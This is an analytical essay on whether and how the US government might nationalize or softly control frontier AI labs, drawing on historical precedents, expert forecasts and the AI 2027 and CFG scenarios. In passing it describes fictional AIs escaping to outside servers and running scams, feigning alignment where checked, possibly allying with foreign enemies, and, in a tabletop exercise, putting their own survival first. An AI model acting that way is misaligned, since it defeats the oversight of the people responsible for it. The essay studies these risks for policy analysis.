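These dates span more than six years, so a forecaster who already expects The Project in 2027 or 2028 can easily find a pair of events that yields that date. Two steps in 2026 make some of the dates that have passed look like partial successes, though neither was a full-scale effort. In June the White House issued an order that, according to The Cairo Review, rejected licensing and created a voluntary channel for the government to examine models before release. The Super Intelligence Force dates from October, and it resembles the weak Uranium Committee more than the Army's bomb program.

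The bomb program offers a plausible order of events. Experts warn officials, who set up a weak committee. A credible technical estimate then persuades someone powerful, and the government makes a commitment whose cost keeps growing. Each stage can last weeks or years.

### Apollo and the defense contractors

Apollo is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project for a huge government project in peacetime. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, but Congress did not fund the Moon program until 1961, after the Soviets had also put the first human in space. According to the Congressional Research Service, Apollo cost $19.4 billion over 14 fiscal years, and its spending peaked in 1966 at about 0.4% of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project at its peak. A rival's public success can thus create some of the political support that a war would. In AI, the equivalent would be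 a Chinese model that clearly outperformed every American one.

Aschenbrenner forecasts much larger sums, though. If Congress spent in one year just $1 trillion of the total he expects, the share of GDP would be about ten times either program's peak. Covid relief reached that size, but the government didn't use it to build anything comparable. His forecast combines the Manhattan Project's organization with the pandemic's budget, and the only American precedent for both together is the Second World War as a whole.

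His comparison of the labs with Boeing and Lockheed Martin extends to what happens after the emergency. Boeing built the B-29 bomber, which by his account cost more than the atomic bomb, and later used what it learned from military aircraft to build the 707 airliner. He thinks AI companies could similarly return to civilian products once the most dangerous period is over. He concedes in a footnote that the arrangement would be unusually private for such a weapon, because the government never lets a company possess a complete nuclear bomb.

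Boeing developed bombers for the military before its jet airliner, whereas the AI labs had large civilian businesses before the Pentagon became an important customer. Zhang, in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* (2025), describes Washington as "standing in line like a customer" for technology it does not control. The Cairo Review nevertheless considers an arrangement like the defense industry's the most likely outcome. The labs would remain privately owned but accept clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. This seems more plausible than a merger, since officials could add the obligations one at a time.

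### Railroads, steel mills and the courts

The closest American precedent for merging rival AI labs is probably the railroads. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) goes back to an 1862 law that let the President seize railroads and telegraph lines when public safety required it. In December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, freight had jammed the lines to the eastern ports, and President Wilson took control of most of the country's railroads under a 1916 statute. The Treasury Secretary ran the competing companies as one system, Congress guaranteed their owners an income, and the government gave the lines back in March 1920.

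jhallard argues that a frontier lab is much more fragile than a railroad, because nobody has a settled recipe for the next model and the few researchers who matter most can leave for a competitor. Officials could run a railroad with its existing track, trains and staff. jhallard imagines the government compelling one lab to cooperate, step by step. Work slows, senior people resign, investors lose confidence, and officials end up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. This is a serious objection to any forecast in which Washington seizes a lab and the lab keeps its lead. The objection weakens as AI takes over more of the research, since a government that held the models would need fewer researchers.

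Washington can also take over one function without taking over the companies. About ten weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration, which replaced private airport screeners with federal employees. The airlines remained private. Washington could take over security at the AI labs in the same way.

President Truman's seizure of the steel mills is the main legal precedent against a sudden takeover. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers announced a national strike. Hours before it was due to start, Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's mills. The companies' presidents had to keep running them for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

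On June 2, less than eight weeks after the order, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, held that the President's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that Truman could instead have ordered the strikers back to work for 80 days under a law he disliked. The Defense Production Act then also contained a seizure procedure, but the government told the Court that it was "much too cumbersome" for the crisis.

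Of the six justices in the majority in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, only Black and William O. Douglas insisted that the President needed specific authority to act in an emergency, according to an encyclopedia entry on the case. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence, and the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls it "the gold standard for analyzing executive power". Jackson thought a President's power was strongest when Congress had authorized the act, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the act went against Congress's will.

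A President who seized an AI lab without a new statute would be in one of the two weaker of the three legal positions that Justice Jackson described in Youngstown, the 1952 steel seizure case. The lab's lawyers would point out that Congress voted in 1947 against allowing seizures in labor disputes, and that it let a later seizure power expire in 1953. Government lawyers could answer that those decisions had nothing to do with AI and that Congress has been silent on seizing AI labs.

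The timing of the case is less comforting for the labs. A district judge blocked Truman's order on April 30, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, so the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court decided. The seizure lasted eight weeks, which made little difference to a steel mill, but officials who seized an AI lab could copy the model weights in the first days, and a court that later returned the company to its owners would have trouble undoing that.

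### How AI differs from the precedents

The most important difference between the Manhattan Project and AI development is probably the source of the money. Private foundations paid for most American uranium research in 1939 and 1940, but they could not have paid for the factories that made the bomb's fuel, which took about 80% of the project's budget, so the scientists needed the government. Martin and Halina estimated that the whole project cost about $30 billion in today's money, and thought only a wealthy state, probably at war, would spend that much on one technical goal. Technology companies now spend far more than that on AI every year, so federal money gives officials less influence over the labs than it gave them over the physicists. Officials have more leverage through permits, electricity, export licenses and protection from spies than through funding.

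AI is also already a commercial product, whereas the atomic bomb had no customers who could object to Army control. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the nuclear comparison for this reason. The Cairo Review quotes him as saying that he "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody", though he happily recommends his chips to family. Huang has an obvious commercial interest in rejecting the comparison. Public use of AI could either discourage or encourage government intervention. Businesses that depend on a model would resist a secret project, but voters and legislators who use AI every day will also find it harder to overlook than uranium research.

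If the government took over only one lab, rivals could hire its staff and win its customers, so a takeover would also have to cover the other leading labs or stop them from training comparable models. Wilson could take over competing railroads because a statute authorized it and Congress had declared war. The United States had also declared war before Roosevelt approved the bomb. The Supreme Court struck down Truman's order despite the fighting in Korea, which Congress never declared a war. Aschenbrenner thinks the military importance of superintelligence will be enough without a war. Apollo offers some precedent for the funding, but it did not force private companies to merge.

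### Alarms that led to little

Forecasters remember the Manhattan Project and Covid because the government eventually responded on an enormous scale. If they choose precedents on that basis, they will overestimate how often an alarm produces such a response. Wellerstein found that almost every week someone called for a "new Manhattan Project", for causes including cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. Almost none of these calls led to a project on the scale of the original.

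The president also called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" in the order that launched the Genesis Mission (Federal Register, 2025), but the mission's $5 billion is only about a twentieth of 0.4% of one year's GDP.

The energy crises of the 1970s are a useful test because officials publicly raised the alarm. Fuel prices rose rapidly after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, and President Carter called the response the "moral equivalent of war". Congress reorganized the energy agencies twice and created the Department of Energy in 1977. Yet federal spending on energy technology peaked at only about 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of the share that went to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, set up to back projects too risky for industry, closed in 1986 after oil prices fell. The Congressional Research Service points to unclear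 goals and to the need for energy technology to succeed in the market, whereas the government itself bought the bombs and Moon rockets. AI also has unclear goals and has to succeed in the market.

The atomic bomb looks less inevitable when other countries are included in the comparison. Scientists in France, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union also knew about fission, but only the United States, the case that forecasters cite, built a bomb during the war. According to Gosling, France fell, Britain lacked the resources, the German government never formed a coherent strategy, and Japan could not spare the materials. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

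Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better model for AI. It grew piecemeal in the private sector while people argued about who should control it, and governments had to regulate it before it could work on a large scale. A forecaster using this model would expect gradual regulation of private companies rather than a Manhattan Project. The grid could be a poor guide if AI research speeds up as much as Aschenbrenner expects, because electricity regulators had decades to do their work.

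## Soft nationalization and expert estimates of government control

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis published *Soft Nationalization* in August 2024, two months after Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and directly dispute his forecast. They think a single government project is unlikely and expect officials to increase control over private labs one policy measure at a time as fears about national security grow.

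Cheng and Katzke give three reasons for doubting that the US government will fully take over AI labs. Officials would worry that a takeover would slow innovation and cause the country to lose its lead. It would also be very hard to carry out, because companies like Google and Meta are worth more than $1 trillion each and have built their AI labs into the rest of their business. And the government can probably get what it wants from the labs without owning them. This last reason is the most persuasive, because an emergency could remove the other obstacles but would not make ownership more useful. Cheng and Katzke add that the government will not slow frontier AI unless China agrees to do the same.

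### The levers, from weakest to strongest

Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of levers and arrange most of them from mild to severe. The table shows nine of the sets, and the other four cover permitted uses of AI, cybersecurity, the containment of dangerous models, and taxes on profits.

| Area | Mild | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring of key data | Inspections and early access to models | Officials permanently stationed in the lab |
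| Management | Government advisers | Joint management committee or board seats | Government appoints executives |
| Projects | One-off contracts | Partnerships to build military models | Labs become part of a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Approval before each run | Ban above a set size |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | Approval of important contracts | Government is the only distributor |
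| Computing power | Reports on chips and clusters | Caps and permits | Government owns the main clusters |
| Staff | Security clearances | Limits on travel and on work for rivals | Government employment, even conscription |
| Research | Classification of some results | Compulsory sharing with an agency | Government owns the intellectual property |
| Shares | Minority stake | Veto rights or a majority stake | Purchase of the whole company |

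Most of these have precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, and in 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Cheng and Katzke base the joint management committee on the War Industries Board of the First World War, and *AI 2027* later used roughly the same form for its Oversight Committee.

Three hypothetical cases show how the levers might work together. In one, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of top researchers with huge cash salaries. The US government responds by restricting where key researchers may work and travel, and by funding joint projects that keep them in the country. In another, set in 2029, American spies learn that China is developing swarms of AI-controlled drones. The government then requires clearances, puts officials on the labs' boards and makes companies obtain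 permits for advanced chips.

The government buys a company outright only in the third case, set in 2035, when a biotech startup's AI has made it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The startup is small enough to buy, and the government wants to end private research of this kind, whereas a leading AI lab would cost far more and the government would want its work to continue.

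In all three cases, the government uses several policy levers at once after a shock. Soft nationalization could therefore advance in jumps, and a big enough jump would look a lot like the sudden awakening that Aschenbrenner predicts.

### Ownership, control and a frightened government

Cheng and Katzke distinguish owning a lab from controlling it. The government might tightly control the use of AI in hacking and weapons, and keep the technology from China, while leaving the lab's shares and most of its commercial products alone. Owning the lab would gain the government little and would bring lawsuits and political trouble.

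An early reader of Cheng and Katzke's essay objected that their argument treats AI too much like an ordinary technology. The reader argued that if officials became really frightened of superintelligence, they would find a way around the legal and economic problems, leading to full nationalization or something indistinguishable from it in practice. Cheng and Katzke replied that officials would probably need several years to become that worried, and would try weaker measures in the meantime.

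The disagreement depends mostly on how fast AI progresses and whether the government can separate dangerous uses from ordinary ones. If the decisive progress takes six months, officials cannot try one lever after another. Separating uses is fairly easy if the danger comes from a specialized tool, but a general-purpose model that writes office software can also write attack software. A government that feared the model itself would want a say over its training and release, which would leave the company little to decide except prices. The reader is probably right about superintelligence, and Cheng and Katzke are probably right about the weaker systems that come before it.

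### The 2025 forecasting workshop

Cheng and Katzke deliberately gave no probabilities. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, held a workshop to produce some, and described it in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. The organizers invited 26 people from a list of 82 candidates, and 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters, and the other five were experts on US AI policy, with experience at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies.

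The three-hour online session followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing those of others. Participants first wrote down their forecasts and reasons. They then read one another's pseudonymous responses, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and made final forecasts, which the organizers averaged. The protocol does not require a consensus, and the organizers thought that a consensus on this question was unlikely and would give a false sense of certainty.

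The milestone was AIR-10, an AI system that makes leading research teams progress ten times faster on algorithms and model designs. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI from after 2022, giving others one week with the new system, and having judges compare the results blind. Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI is similar.

The organizers counted a project as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished model to use as it wished. A project would not qualify if the President could halt a company's training run but the government never received the model, or if the government received a copy of a model it had no part in developing. A project could qualify without the government owning any shares in the company, because the definition depends on control rather than ownership.

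Assuming that someone in the United States would be the first to develop AIR-10, by the end of 2035, participants gave an average probability of 34% that a government-led project would build and acquire it. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%, but with so few participants, the gap could easily be due to chance. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all available information. These ranges averaged 11% to 61%.

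### How the 34% divides

| Form of project | Probability | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several labs | 14% | The government need not pick a winner | Rivals may cooperate badly |
| Single private contractor | 9% | Companies may prefer a contract to coercion | The government would have to pick a winner |
| Government lab | 4% | It could hire staff if private AGI research were illegal | Government labs are far behind |
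| Company nationalized partway through | 4% | A disaster could demand quick action | Officials may not recognize the decisive training run in time |
| Company compelled by law | 3% | A rival's breakthrough could demand quick action | Companies already want to build AIR-10 |

The consortium and the contractor together account for about two thirds of the 34%. Nationalization and legal compulsion, the most dramatic options in a story, add up to only 7 percentage points. Participants estimated a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian agency such as the Energy Department, would control a government-led project.

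A narrative forecast has to choose one of these paths. The Project in *Situational Awareness* most resembles the consortium, which participants considered the most likely government-led form but gave only a 14% chance. If the military is also in charge, and the 46% applies equally to every form, the probability falls to about 6%. Specifying what happens with China, Congress or the date would lower it further. Participants gave a 66% chance that there would be no government-led project, but this covers everything from almost no regulation to a government that closely supervises the labs and demands a copy of the finished model. Most of what Cheng and Katzke predict falls within that range.

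A scenario about one path can still be useful if its lessons apply to the others. The IAPS team recommends work that would help in either case, such as protecting model weights. A plan that works only if the government merges the labs is much riskier.

The 34% figure is rough. The organizers showed participants data on 35 past American technologies, grouped into five partly overlapping classes. Government-led projects accounted for 78% of the megaprojects and 57% of the technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, but only 23% of the important AI systems. A statistical tool that weighted the five classes equally gave AIR-10 a 59% chance of coming from a government-led project. Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, mostly by small amounts. Their caution seems reasonable, since private investors are paying for AI.

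The IAPS report also mentions a much lower estimate of 13% from the forecasting site Metaculus, though for a different milestone, "transformative AI".

Timing was one of the main arguments for a low estimate. Four participants thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could organize a project. One doubted that officials would notice the milestone: "I expect labs to easily break it without any government attention." Rapid AI progress since the workshop strengthens this argument. The government's increased interest in frontier models weakens it, but the government would still need to organize a project in time.

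### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

Forecasters can also avoid committing to one path by writing several scenarios. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios with two endings each and assigns no probabilities to them. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI automates AI research and whether one actor or many dominate. The leading American lab is a fictional company called FrontierAI.

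| Scenario | What prompts Washington | What the US government does |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | In one ending, a wave of AI-assisted ransomware | Bans open publication of the largest models; does little in the other ending |
| Big AI | Deepfakes of the President, and lobbying by the labs | Restricts powerful open models |
| Diplomacy | An AI copies itself to outside servers and steals money | Calls for a pause in releases, then agrees limits with China |
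| Arms race | FrontierAI demonstrates new hacking abilities | Secretly brings three labs together in government data centers |
| Take-off | China consolidates its AI industry | Puts officials on company boards and vets staff |

The two endings of Big AI show how much the government's choice of policy can matter. In one, the government effectively prohibits the release of open models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Europe responds by building its own, and competition survives. In the other, an executive order stops cloud companies from hosting the training of such models, even abroad. The resulting dispute leads American companies to suspend their services in Europe.

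Diplomacy describes the role of a federal agency in the most detail. FrontierAI voluntarily gives its new model to CAISI, which finds that the model could speed up pathogen design and asks for a delay. CAISI later approves a staged release, and the model then escapes and makes about $140,000, mainly through scams. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to let their companies release more capable models, although both continue to develop them in private. One ending leads to an international licensing treaty. In the other, safety research stalls, and the President allows FrontierAI to run its research agents on classified Energy Department computers.

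Arms race is the only scenario that includes something like The Project. About 200 trusted employees and officials know about the project, and the companies lie to the rest of their staff. The scenario ends in either a war over Taiwan or an uneasy truce with outside inspectors. It places the hacking demonstration in mid-2026. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model over similar hacking abilities in April 2026, but the government responded publicly with a voluntary testing channel.

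In Take-off, the scenario with the fastest progress, the US government never creates its own project. CFG assumes that officials would consider one too cumbersome and would support private "national champions" instead. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects rapid progress to push the government to take charge. The workshop participants who worried about timing would probably agree with CFG.

The five scenarios differ widely in what prompts the government to act and which powers it uses, but the President nearly always makes the decision. In every scenario except Plateau, company executives also lobby the White House or show officials what their models can do. The President therefore learns about AI largely from the companies that the government might need to control. Together, the ten endings give a good sense of what the government might do, but much less of how agencies, courts and Congress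 might disagree about it.

### Levers in use in 2025 and 2026

The Cairo Review concluded in 2026 that soft nationalization was "already underway". Its essay describes three stages before any outright takeover. The government first gains visibility through reports and tests, then requires permission for some releases, and finally brings the labs into classified work and gives them priority for chips and power. The essay lists four developments that could speed this up:

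- a model with clearly dangerous abilities
- a major training run that officials discover too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a Chinese breakthrough or similar shock

There is good evidence for the first stage. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary testing by CAISI, although the Commerce Department soon took down the page announcing it. The June 2026 executive order's 30-day process for early government access is also voluntary. But according to The Cairo Review, several AI executives now believe that officials expect such access whether or not the law requires it. The government also temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, an early sign of the second stage.

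Personal ties between the labs and the government have also grown, but not in the way Cheng and Katzke describe. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Meta's chief technology officer. Neither step gave the government a vote in a company's decisions, and the commissions may have given the companies more influence over the Army than it gained over them.

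But government control has not grown steadily. President Trump canceled Biden's reporting requirements in 2025 and loosened some restrictions on chip exports. Soft nationalization is also such a broad idea that almost any new rule can count as evidence for it. The prediction that control will keep increasing is easier to test, and the evidence so far is mixed.

Government control could also grow without anyone planning it. In jhallard's thought experiment about a coerced lab, the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. Officials guarantee its debts to prevent a wider financial crisis and demand board seats in return.

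### The 2026 debate over public ownership

The government's 2025 stake in Intel gave it very little control over the company. Under the terms Intel announced, the government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. By June 2026 it also held shares in mining and quantum computing companies, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). It often obtained them in exchange for federal money that had originally come without any requirement to give up shares.

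Proposals for government stakes in AI labs came from very different people. TechSpot reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI first raised the idea with President Trump in 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks about government equity. On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares (Fortune, 2026). Three days later, Trump confirmed that the administration was considering stakes in leading AI developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026).

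The main public argument was about money. The Miami Herald's *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* attributes the President's interest to concern that ordinary Americans will not share in the industry's profits. The options included government representatives on company boards, special taxes, and federal funding in exchange for shares. Cheng and Katzke had listed share purchases among their levers, but expected national security to be the main reason for using them. The strongest security measures of 2026, including the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic, did not involve ownership.

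Opposition came mainly from supporters of free markets. Ma (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against government stakes but admitted that Sanders's idea appealed even to some conservatives. Adam Thierer argued in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control. According to another R Street Institute article, government ownership of important technology companies reliably leads to "stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". The wider record is more mixed; the freight railroad Conrail, for example, became profitable under government ownership before its sale in 1987.

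A few people have discussed outright nationalization. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review treats this language as contingency planning.

By July, Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give the government 5% of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). An ordinary 5% stake would not let officials stop a training run or delay a release. It could make them more reluctant to try, since the public fund would lose money whenever a restriction lowered the companies' share prices. A "golden share" with veto rights, like the one the government obtained in U.S. Steel in 2025, would give the government much more control, even if the share were worth almost nothing.

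## AI 2027: how the White House and the agencies become involved

Until the fall of 2027, the US government in *AI 2027* controls OpenBrain mainly through a Pentagon contract. It doesn't buy shares or merge labs, so the story is closer to soft nationalization than to The Project. But Cheng and Katzke expected officials to spend years on the steps of soft nationalization, and in *AI 2027* most of them happen between February and August 2027.

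OpenBrain numbers its models, from Agent-1 in late 2025 to Agent-3 in the spring of 2027.

| Date | Trigger | Lever | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 can hack and could help design bioweapons | None | OpenBrain, which reassures officials |
| Late 2026 | AI agents become useful for military work | Other transaction agreement | The Pentagon |
| February 2027, before the theft | OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 | Extra security terms in the contract | The President, on the advice of tech leaders |
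| February 2027, after the theft | China steals Agent-2 | Military and intelligence staff inside OpenBrain; cyberattacks on China | The White House and the President |
| May 2027 | A briefing on Agent-3 and fear of leaks | Security clearances, required by the contract | Not specified |
| August 2027 | AIs visibly dominate AI research | Export controls, orders to OpenBrain, wiretaps | The White House |

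### Before February 2027

In AI 2027, Agent-1 is good at hacking and could give terrorists substantial help with biological weapons. OpenBrain tells officials that it has "aligned" the model so that it will refuse malicious requests, and no official asks for evidence. The company's own safety researchers are less confident because they cannot see inside the model well enough to know whether it is committed to honesty or has only learned to behave well where they can check.

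In 2026 the Pentagon hires OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project specifies an other transaction agreement with a DX rating, but says it is "not at all confident" about this arrangement and chose it to be concrete. The rating means that the government in the scenario is already using the mildest part of the Defense Production Act.

In the original text, the Pentagon "begins" contracting with OpenBrain in late 2026. The AI Futures Project has since changed the web version to say that the Pentagon is "scaling up" its contracts, probably because the actual Pentagon awarded leading AI companies $200 million contracts in July 2025, as Egan and colleagues note, more than a year earlier than in the scenario.

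Agent-2 arrives in January 2027. Safety tests suggest that if it escaped and tried to survive, it might be able to hack into other servers and copy itself there. OpenBrain decides not to release it, and only a small group knows its full capabilities. The group consists of 200 OpenBrain researchers, 50 officials and some Chinese spies. Fifteen of the officials work in the White House, and ten each work at the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Only five come from the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), which specializes in testing such models. None of the officials work for Congress, the State Department or the Justice Department.

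### The President's choice in February

In AI 2027, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the AI Safety Institute because it considers the executive branch "basically the only actor that can stop them now". If the company hid the model, officials might find out anyway and be displeased. The White House can also help the company by cutting red tape, assisting with security, overriding state laws and perhaps slowing down competitors. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project dismisses Congress and the courts as too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the President.

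The officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability. The model is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The top priority is always the current crisis, such as a military buildup around Taiwan or a new war in the Middle East.

Someone suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, but other cabinet officials call the idea premature. A staffer writes a memo with options that range from business as usual to full nationalization. The President, who has seen the model and the options, defers to advisers from the tech industry, who argue that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He only adds security requirements to the Pentagon contract.

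In AI 2027, the President acts more forcefully after China steals Agent-2. The White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team, and the President authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival.

### Clearances, allies and a dangerous release

By May the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, which codes better than any human. They agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what that means. OpenBrain has no immediate plans to release its best models, so officials do not expect people to lose their jobs for some time, and they concentrate on security.

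The model weights now seem fairly safe. OpenBrain's research secrets are harder to protect, because many are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and its employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. The Pentagon contract therefore requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to have a security clearance within two months. Officials speed up the process, and most employees get their clearances in time. This timeline is optimistic, since high-level clearances usually take many months.

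OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and people who sympathize with AI safety concerns, whom the company or the government fears will become whistleblowers. Nobody has a right to a security clearance, so those removed would have little chance of winning in court. The work hardly suffers because AIs already do so much of it. One spy, who is not a Chinese national, keeps access and continues to send secrets to Beijing.

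The clearances probably also make the government less well informed, because officials have just helped to remove some of the employees who worry about safety, and these employees are the most likely to tell them that something is wrong with a model. The policy doesn't prevent leaks either, since a whistleblower gives a safety memo to the press in October.

America's allies know even less. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement covered only external deployment. The company keeps its best models for internal use, so it does not have to share them with the institute.

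In July OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its best model. Outside evaluators get it only a week before the release. One of them retrains it on public data about biological weapons and finds that it gives amateurs frighteningly good instructions. The government believes that if terrorists obtained the weights, there would be a significant chance that the model could destroy civilization. OpenBrain releases the model anyway, but keeps the weights on its own servers, and users find it very hard to get around the model's safeguards. Rival companies push for immediate regulation, but OpenBrain has the President's support.

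This is arguably the least believable part of the scenario's account of the government. Officials who wanted clearances for every researcher in May would probably at least ask for a delay in July. In 2026 the real government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, presumably a less dangerous model than the one in the scenario.

### August 2027

The White House finally understands the pace of AI progress in August. When AI only doubled or tripled the speed of research, officials could think of it as a very good assistant. OpenBrain's research now moves about 25 times faster than it would without AI, and the mood among informed officials is as grim as in the worst years of the Cold War. They ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence or leave an opponent defenseless against cyberattacks.

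The President, who is used to people flattering him and then betraying him, also worries that the AIs might be doing the same. OpenBrain assures him, much as it assured officials in 2025, that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient.

The administration tightens export controls on chips and orders OpenBrain to cut more of its internet connections. It wiretaps OpenBrain employees and catches the last spy. Federal investigators ordinarily need a court order to wiretap Americans for intelligence purposes, which requires probable cause that the target works for a foreign power. AI 2027 doesn't mention a court, though employees might have agreed to some monitoring when they received their clearances. The United States also gives its closest intelligence partners, the Five Eyes countries, limited access to Agent-3 to build goodwill in case of a conflict.

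Officials prepare four contingency plans:

- If the American lead is in danger, use the Defense Production Act to take other companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.
- As a last resort, attack Chinese data centers with conventional weapons.
- If an AI goes rogue, shut down any data center where something suspicious happens.
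- Negotiate an arms control treaty with China.

The first plan is legally doubtful. The AI Futures Project admits in a footnote that it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the other companies' chief executives resisted, and suggests that the government might buy them off. The Act lets the President allocate "facilities", so an order requiring rivals to rent their computers to OpenBrain has some legal basis. Taking the buildings outright would look much more like using the requisition power that expired in 1953.

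Only a small group works on the plan for responding to a rogue AI. Defense officials doubt that such an AI could do much alone, but fear that it might ally with a foreign enemy. A footnote compares the AI to Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital, allied with its local rivals and returned to destroy it.

Diplomats consider how a treaty might work and note that large data centers are hard to hide. But the administration prefers to increase its lead, and China's approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement.

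### Why officials hold back

The AI Futures Project gives different reasons for the restraint of different people in government. Most of the government does nothing because of secrecy, since only 50 officials know about Agent-2 and the best public models are months behind, a gap that starts in 2026. Safety researchers had long warned about AI that automates AI research, mainly because a company using it internally could speed up progress until people struggled to keep up and make it safe. OpenBrain cites the same danger as a reason not to inform the public.

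The President is among the best informed, so his behavior must be explained by something other than secrecy, and part of the explanation is disbelief. Superintelligence sounds like science fiction, and most people keep underestimating progress even as earlier science fiction comes true. As evidence, the AI Futures Project cites an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who predicted "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" but wanted to avoid "sci-fi baggage" and told people who expected even faster change to "touch grass". A cabinet secretary is unlikely to make bolder predictions than the head of a frontier lab.

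AI 2027 treats bureaucracy as an obstacle mainly in 2026, when procurement rules slow down the Pentagon. After that, the government adds terms to an existing contract, which is much quicker than writing a new one.

In AI 2027, the administration continues the AI race even though OpenBrain is unpopular. By July only 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove. The administration offers job training and unemployment insurance and points to the booming stock market, but it doesn't restrict OpenBrain, because it thinks the alternative to racing is a catastrophic defeat by China. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how strongly the President fears China, since the same poll numbers would lead to regulation if he feared the voters more.

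Fear of China also determines which problems the government takes seriously. Between February and August, the government sends personnel into a private company, attacks a foreign lab, vets a workforce and wiretaps employees. Its response to an AI that may be misaligned, by contrast, consists of questions to OpenBrain, a small planning group and a shutdown system.

### How the exercises informed the story

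*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from dozens of experts on AI governance. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the scenario was his team's "best guess at each moment" of what would most likely happen next. The government's restraint in *AI 2027* is therefore a prediction. By contrast, he called *AI 2040: Plan A* deliberately optimistic about the government's choices.

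An exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one with a dozen players. Two played the President and the White House Chief of Staff, and another represented the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests.

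There is little published evidence on how people playing the US government behave in these games. The AI Futures Project says that governments are "sometimes" inattentive, cyberattacks happen in every game, and most games end with superintelligence. The project does not report how often the player acting as President nationalizes a lab, invokes the Defense Production Act or seeks a deal.

The format also limits what anyone can learn from the games. Two players who must make several months of decisions in half an hour will rarely act out a dispute between the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. They know the game is about superintelligence, so they are probably quicker than real officials to believe in it. When they still let the company take charge, that supports the forecast, but only weakly, because they may be imitating the passive government they expect.

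The standard exercise also begins in April 2027, after the theft, so it can help predict the clearances in May and the contingency plans in August, but not the President's restraint in February. For events before April, the AI Futures Project relies on its own judgment about when governments will intervene.

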